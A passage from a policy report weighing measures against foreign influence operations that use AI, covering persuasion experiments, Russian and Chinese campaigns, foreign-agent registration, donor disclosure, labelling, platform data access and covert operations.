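IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. The incident channel could help build trust in the meantime. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system and Beijing reported it promptly, the report would embarrass China and might reveal something about its technology, so Americans could take it more seriously than another promise. Chinese leaders could judge American reports the same way, but Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

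## Which rules would answer hostile influence, and what would they cost?

Rules on hidden money, fake accounts and platform data are the most likely to help against hostile influence, and they would hardly affect the speed of AI development. Rules on AI models would help less, because foreign operators can use small models that no regulator controls. These operators also still have trouble finding people to persuade, even though AI can be very persuasive in conversation.

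### Does foreign propaganda call for AI regulation?

Abiri recommends three kinds of rule. Provenance standards would attach a tamper-evident record of its origin and any changes to an image or video. Disclosure rules would make platforms explain how their algorithms choose what to recommend. Liability rules would let people sue platforms that ignored foreseeable harm. Without such rules, Abiri reasons, spreading falsehoods costs AI developers and platforms almost nothing.

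The argument fits some cases well. Abiri cites a fake video of Joe Biden swearing, which got 28 million views without a label, and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly lowered share prices in May 2023. The argument is a poor fit for the 2026 posts against data centres. It was already fairly obvious that the cartoons were computer-generated, and a provenance record would not have shown that the people posting them were in China. Liability would hardly have applied, because complaining about electricity prices is lawful.

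Liability would also tend to make platforms delete lawful posts, because they gain little from any single post and could be sued over it. A data-centre developer could then silence critics by threatening to sue the platforms that carried their complaints.

Abiri's proposals mostly concern how content spreads. A government could adopt all of them without slowing model training, so they do not support pacing.

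### How persuasive is AI?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

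The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
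| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The AI models won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human speed and length. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

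A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

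Written propaganda seems to gain less from AI than conversation does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21 points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. So the main benefit of AI-written articles and posts to an operator is lower cost. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters with facts and evidence, but notes that most research has covered public policy and used American or British participants.

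### Finding an audience

Hackenburg's participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, whereas a foreign operator has to find strangers and keep them talking without paying them. An operator would need about 20 million conversations as effective as those in the experiment to raise average agreement with a policy by one point among the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. It would need about 137 million for a one-point effect to remain several months later.

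Local disputes are more exposed. In a town of 2,000 adults, about 155 conversations would produce the same one-point immediate effect.

Some AI-made content reaches a large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that mix invented events into what looks like news. A foreign state might buy such a channel or copy its methods. An earlier pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, which praised Chinese technology among other things, drew 120 million views. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) nevertheless found little engagement from real viewers.

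### How Russian and Chinese operators use AI

The clearest measurement of AI's effect on an influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and the instructions to the model sometimes appeared in the published text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of the site's articles and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Survey respondents found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

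The site's greatest success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people shared it, including members of Congress. The AI articles were probably mainly filler to make the site look like a real newspaper. Other things may also have changed when the operators adopted AI, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

AI is now routine in foreign influence operations in Europe and elsewhere. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 involved AI, up from 41 the year before. The EEAS thinks the effect was limited because the operators put quantity before quality and real users seldom responded. Its figures come from a selective sample, and it could not attribute 65% of the incidents to a particular state.

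On X, by contrast, operators seem to be posting less. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that persistent pro-Russia and pro-China accounts halved their number of posts from 2024 to 2026. The median number of languages used by pro-Russia accounts rose from two to six. Both groups also used more images. The proportion of original posts that included one doubled among pro-China accounts and rose more than fourfold among pro-Russia ones. Most accounts still drew little response, typically one reaction for every three to 50 posts, but about 15 pro-Russia accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers.

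The two sets of findings are compatible, because AI makes it easy to fill a website, but X can suspend accounts that post too much. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that sells this kind of analysis, also left out disposable accounts, so it would have missed operations like the January campaign against data centres.

Operators may also reach people through other companies' chatbots. The EEAS suspects a Russian network of flooding the internet with articles in many languages so that AI developers will use them as training data. Sadeghi (2025) reports that chatbots already repeat falsehoods planted by Russia, China and Iran. Limiting the speed of AI development would not help, but developers could choose their sources more carefully.

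### Foreign-agent registration

FARA, the American law on registering foreign agents, has made some open propaganda easier to trace. China Daily's American distributor and the American arm of CGTN have both registered, so anyone can look up what they spend. FARA does not cover a contractor who posts from China.

The registration law is also hard to enforce against people who have stopped lobbying for a foreign government. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Steve Wynn, a casino owner, alleging that he had lobbied President Trump in 2017 at the request of Chinese officials. Wynn denied acting as their agent, and an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the department could not make him register for work that had ended. Congress could close this gap by requiring people to register even after the work has ended. It could also narrow an exemption that lets lobbyists for foreign companies file less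 detailed reports under domestic lobbying law.

The United Kingdom opened its foreign influence register in July 2025. Anyone whom a foreign power directs to influence elections, ministers or members of parliament must register within 28 days of making the arrangement. A stricter tier covers almost any activity on behalf of countries the government names, initially Russia and Iran but not China. The scheme is too new to judge, and a campaign aimed only at a local planning committee may fall outside it.

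A parliamentary committee concluded in March 2024 that Australia's register, which dates from 2018, had serious flaws and had not achieved its purpose. The register had already caused controversy in 2019, when officials demanded documents from the Australian organiser of a conservative conference in Sydney that had an American co-host. They also asked one of the speakers, former prime minister Tony Abbott, to register, and he refused. The organiser challenged the law, but a majority of the High Court upheld it.

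Governments have used foreign-agent registration laws against dissent. In 1951 the United States prosecuted W.E.B. Du Bois, the historian and civil rights leader, after his peace group circulated a petition against nuclear weapons without registering. There was some reason for suspicion because the petition came from a Soviet-backed movement, but prosecutors could not show that Du Bois had acted as the movement's agent, and the judge acquitted him. In 2018 two Republican congressmen asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, whether it should register because of its work in China.

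Authoritarian governments go much further than democracies in using laws against foreign influence. The European External Action Service (EEAS) reports that Russia has used its laws on foreign agents, extremism, treason and terrorism against more than 1,000 people and organisations. Georgia's ruling party adopted a foreign-agent law in 2025 that it presented as a copy of the American one. To limit abuse, a foreign-influence law should require evidence that a foreign state directed or paid for the work.

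### Disclosure of nonprofit funding

Since 2020, American advocacy groups have not had to give their donors' names even to the tax authority. A disclosure law could require any group that lobbies or campaigns on public decisions to publish large foreign gifts, including those routed through another organisation.

Whether such a law revealed anything would depend on its details. Singham is an American citizen, so a rule on gifts from foreign nationals would miss him. He also gave much of his money through a charitable fund, so a rule that required disclosure of only the organisation that made the final payment would miss him too. A law that covered large donors living abroad and traced the money back to them might have shown whether he paid for campaigns against data centres, but not whether the Chinese government told him to.

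Many donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, whose members risked losing their jobs or worse, and the Supreme Court blocked the demand in 1958. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. California had accidentally put many such records online. The EU's highest court ruled against a Hungarian law on foreign-funded groups in 2020, partly because it stigmatised the groups.

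A high disclosure threshold would protect most small donors. A fair law would also require groups campaigning for and against data centres to disclose their foreign backers on the same terms. Outright bans are riskier. Ohio's 2024 ban on foreign money in ballot campaigns also covered permanent residents, who live and pay taxes there.

### Platform data for outside researchers

Researchers need platform data to learn whether real people saw a fake account's posts. DiResta says that when Twitter still shared such data, researchers sometimes disagreed with the company about who was responsible. Platforms can see login patterns and internet addresses that outsiders cannot, but those clues do not always identify who employs the people running the accounts.

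The European Union requires the largest platforms to give researchers some access to their data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request non-public data to study risks to society. The European Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no comparable law.

Uneven access to platform data distorts what investigators find. X accounted for 88% of the material the EEAS recorded in 2025, partly because its data were easier to obtain. A similar operation on a closed platform could go unnoticed.

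Data access can keep people from exaggerating an influence operation, though it does not stop the operation itself. It also puts privacy at risk. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. A government could also use such access to identify its critics. Regulators can reduce both risks by removing names, keeping the data on secure computers, and refusing requests from police and political campaigns.

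### Labels on AI-generated content

A label can be a visible notice, a hidden watermark or a provenance record. Abiri cites detection rates above 95% for some marked images. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic content, and China has its own labelling rules.

Labels help most against forgeries presented as recordings of real events. They probably do little against persuasion, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less convincing. Propagandists also don't always hide their use of AI. In *Generative Propaganda*, a study of Taiwan and India, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found that Indian creators often made it obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Text is also hard to mark because anyone can copy or rephrase it.

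Labelling rules can burden satire. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election content after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody sued. Provenance records that reveal whose phone took a video could also endanger people who film police violence. A sensible rule would therefore let people remove identifying details and would not treat an unmarked video as false.

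### Checks on who uses powerful models

AI companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. Such checks would address both covert propaganda and distillation through fraudulent accounts, and would make each new fake account more expensive.

These rules would work better against distillation than against propaganda, because propagandists don't need a particular strong model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines how small models on ordinary computers could run consistent fake personas, though their consistency might make them easier to detect.

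Driving operators away from commercial models would also make their campaigns harder to detect, because operators who run models on their own computers leave no records with an AI company. OpenAI discovered the data-centre campaign because the operators used ChatGPT. It similarly uncovered a campaign built around a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia, although OpenAI believes that campaign reached relatively few people.

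Identity checks could harm the people authoritarian governments persecute. A Chinese dissident may use a VPN and a false name for the same reasons as a propagandist. Companies could limit the harm by checking only customers who send very large numbers of requests or want the most dangerous capabilities.

### The American bodies that closed

The State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked and exposed foreign propaganda until Congress let its authority expire in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor in April 2025. The Attorney General disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in the same memo that limited FARA charges. Stanford University let key contracts at its Internet Observatory lapse in 2024. DiResta, who worked there, blames political pressure, but Stanford denied dismantling the observatory for that reason.

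Critics accused these bodies of censoring Americans through intermediaries. The Global Engagement Center had given a grant to a British group that rated news sites, and the group later put several American conservative outlets on a list of the riskiest sites. The State Department said the grant was for work abroad. Two of the outlets sued, arguing that such ratings cost them advertising. The observatory had also helped run a project that reported false election claims to platforms in 2020. Platforms labelled, removed or restricted about a third of the links it sent them, and many of those posts came from Americans.

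DiResta replies that the center sent the 2020 project only 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The project passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions, and no tip included a request to remove anyone. This answers the charge that the center ordered censorship but does not fully answer the wider objection, because a platform may find it hard to ignore a warning from a project with government contacts, even one without a request.

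The closures have left fewer independent people to check claims about foreign influence. The observatory published more than 70 analyses, some of which found that an alarming network had no audience. DiResta thinks platforms would once have shared their findings on the data-centre accounts, but almost three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's. She also reports that a State Department contractor has advertised for researchers to do much the same work again.

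France has a narrower agency, Viginum, founded in 2021. It investigates only foreign digital interference, works from public data and answers to an ethics committee. It can publish its findings but cannot order a platform to remove anything. An American agency with the same limits would avoid most of the objections to the old one.

### Should democracies run covert operations of their own?

The United States has already used covert influence tactics itself. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described fake accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Meta later linked the accounts it had removed to people associated with the American military. Most of the fake accounts' posts got a handful of reactions at best, and fewer than a fifth of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts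 in Twitter's data openly declared their link to the military.

Reuters reported in June 2024 that the Pentagon had used at least 300 fake accounts to attack China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines in 2020 and 2021, when Filipinos had few other vaccines available. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign, but if it worked, it could have killed people in a friendly country.

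Defenders of covert work can point out that China censors open foreign broadcasts, so hidden accounts may be the only way to reach its public. Reuters reported that in 2019 Trump authorised the CIA to spread criticism of Xi's government on Chinese social media. The operation's effect is unknown.

A covert influence operation against Chinese AI would probably backfire. If American agents secretly encouraged Chinese people to oppose data centres or demand more safety, Beijing could dismiss sincere Chinese advocates of caution as foreign tools. Exposure would also reduce the trust needed for any agreement on the pace of AI development. Democracies can instead broadcast openly or sanction the companies that run hostile operations. The US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies in March 2024 over a network of counterfeit news sites. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, wants to extend sanctions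 to companies that supply operators with websites and other services.

### The measures compared

The entries for AI development are estimates, since nobody has measured what these measures would do to its pace.

| Measure | Tactic it addresses | Effect on the pace of AI development | Cost to an open society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-agent registration | Hidden direction of lobbyists and campaign groups | None | High if the law covers people who only share a foreign state's views |
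| Disclosure of large gifts from abroad | Hidden funding of campaigns, petitions and lawsuits | None directly | Moderate; some donors risk harassment |
| Platform data for researchers | Fake accounts and exaggerated claims about them | None | Low with strong privacy rules |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Forged images, audio and video | Very small | Low to moderate; can burden satire and anonymous witnesses |
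| Platform liability | Harmful content that platforms ignore | Very small | High; encourages removal of lawful speech |
| Customer checks by AI companies | Distillation, and propaganda made with commercial models | Small, through lost sales and delays for users | Moderate; excludes some people who need anonymity |
| A public agency that exposes foreign operations | Covert accounts and forged news sites | None | Low if it cannot judge or remove domestic speech |
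| Sanctions on operators | Contractors and companies that serve them | None | Low if the attribution is sound |
| Covert operations abroad | None directly; meant as retaliation or persuasion | None at home | High; deceives the public abroad and damages trust |
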